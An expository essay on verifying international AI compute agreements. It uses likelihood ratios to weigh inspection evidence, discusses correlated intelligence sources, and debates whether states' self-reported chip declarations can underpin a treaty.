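A likelihood ratio is a way of measuring how much a piece of evidence should change a government's mind. It compares how probable the evidence would be if a state were hiding compute with how probable it would be if the state were complying. The government multiplies its earlier odds by this ratio:

new odds of hiding = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that a rival has a secret cluster. The rival then files a declaration listing all its publicly known sites. It would file the same declaration whether or not it had a secret cluster, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability remains 10%.

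An intelligence search is different because its result depends partly on whether there is anything to find. Suppose that a search misses a hidden site 30% of the time and wrongly flags a compliant state 5% of the time. It may help to imagine 1,000 states, of which 100 are hiding a cluster and 900 are complying:

| Evidence | Hiding states (of 100) | Compliant states (of 900) | Likelihood ratio | Chance that such a state is hiding a cluster |
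|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean declaration, unchecked | 100 | 900 | 1 | 10% |
| Search finds nothing | 30 | 855 | 0.32 | 3.4% |
| Search finds something | 70 | 45 | 14 | 61% |
| Declaration passes a check against sales records | 40 | 855 | 0.42 | 4.5% |

The last row assumes that 95% of compliant states would pass the check, but only 40% of states with something to hide would. A declaration that passes is then nearly as reassuring as the clean intelligence search, because a state with something to hide would have trouble producing one. All of these inputs are illustrative. Nobody knows the real rates for AI sites, and they would vary with the size of the site and how skillfully it was hidden.

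If the search were for clusters of a few hundred chips and missed 90% of such clusters, finding nothing would lower the probability only from 10% to about 9.5%. Finding nothing in a search for small clusters is therefore little better as evidence than an unchecked declaration. The starting probability also matters. If a state had little reason to cheat and the government started at 1%, a search that found something would raise the probability to only 12%, so the alarm would probably be false.

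Some doubt remains even after a successful search, and whether a 3.4% chance of a hidden cluster is low enough is a political decision. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. Each number reflected how much doubt a government was prepared to accept, and neither came from a seismologist. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not ban underground tests. Negotiators of an AI compute deal could have the same argument about the 3.4%, and an opponent of the deal would only need to describe one way of hiding a cluster that inspectors might miss.

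### When two sources are really one

If two independent searches both found something, the likelihood ratio would be 14 × 14, or 196, and the probability of hiding would rise from 10% to about 96%. But if the second agency had only received the first agency's report, its agreement would add no evidence, and the probability would stay at 61%, the same as after one search.

Even partial dependence makes agreement between agencies considerably weaker evidence. If the second agency repeats the first agency's finding half the time and does its own search the other half, agreement between them raises the probability to only about 72%. Both would wrongly accuse a compliant state in about one in 38 cases, compared with about one in 400 if their searches were independent, because the second agency often copies the first one's mistake.

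This problem is common because information about AI compute passes through many people and organizations. Nvidia and Megaspeed, for example, both relied on the same site visits to reassure the public. Before counting sources as separate evidence, a government should trace each one back to whoever saw the chips, the invoice or the meter.

Two sources can miss the same projects even if they share no information. Wasil and colleagues suggest combining methods so that each covers the others' weaknesses, but a small project can evade several at once. Suppose intelligence misses 30% of hidden projects and whistleblowers miss 60%. If the misses were independent, both would miss 18%. Now suppose half of the projects are large, with miss rates of 5% and 35%, and half are small, with miss rates of 55% and 85%. The averages are unchanged, but if misses are independent within each group, both sources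 miss 24% of all projects, and nearly all of those are small.

Baker and colleagues claim that their six layers of verification are largely independent. This seems fair for a power sensor and a whistleblower, but less so for whistleblowers, interviews and human agents, because a small, loyal team could defeat all three.

### Is self-reporting a foundation or a supplement?

Scher and colleagues call mandatory reporting "a foundation" for locating chips and bringing them under monitoring. One argument for this is that owners have more detailed information than anyone else. An owner can give the serial number and position of every chip, while an outsider has to infer what a building contains from its roof or electricity bill.

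A declaration also makes intelligence more useful by narrowing the search. Suppose satellites find 301 large data centres in a country, one of which is secret. If owners have declared the other 300, only the secret one is left to check. If honest owners forgot to declare 2% of their sites, seven would be left, and inspectors could visit them all within the 20 challenge inspections a year that the draft treaty allows. But if only a third of honest owners reported, as in the first round of the EU's data-centre database, 201 sites would be left, and visiting them all would take about ten years.

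Inspectors can also show a declaration to other governments more easily than an intercepted call. The draft treaty would not give its technical body an intelligence service, so the body would depend on member states for secret information. A small country could hardly check what the United States or China chose to pass on, but it could compare a declaration with sales records. Finding a single undeclared server hall is also enough to show that a signed declaration was false, without anyone having to prove what the hall was for. Baker and colleagues add that a treaty could treat refusal to cooperate as a breach in itself, which would discourage states from staying silent.

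The other position is that self-reports are inadequate without outside oversight. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief that gives the views of independent scientists and not necessarily the UN's, holds that the self-reporting requirements in EU, US and Chinese rules don't replace external oversight and verification. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly warn that a treaty without a search for hidden sites "monitors only the compute that actors choose to show", and they expect that search to be the first part of a treaty to fail as dangerous AI comes to need less compute. Syria's undeclared chemical weapons are a precedent for this kind of concealment.

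More detailed reporting can also expose secrets. Daley argues that even a series of rounded totals might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if an analyst combined them with satellite images and job advertisements. States would then want to report less, and their rivals would have more doubt and demand more access. Better AI analysis could make both problems worse by extracting more secrets from the same report.

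The two positions are closer than they sound. Scher and colleagues want sales records and inspections to check what owners report. The UN Scientific Advisory Board accepts self-reporting as a possible first step, because secure monitoring built into chips would take years. The experts it cites give estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to never. The Board also describes a system in which a developer notifies a government or an international body before a large training run, and the cloud company checks that notice before providing the chips. This would add a third-party check when it matters most, but it would not cover developers that own their chips, since they would not need a cloud company.

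The remaining disagreement is about how far to rely on declarations before anyone can check them. Collecting them early is worthwhile even so, because an owner who has committed to a list of serial numbers will find it harder to change that list later. But a government would be unwise to give up chips or pause its own training in return for a rival's declaration if it has no way to check what the rival declared.
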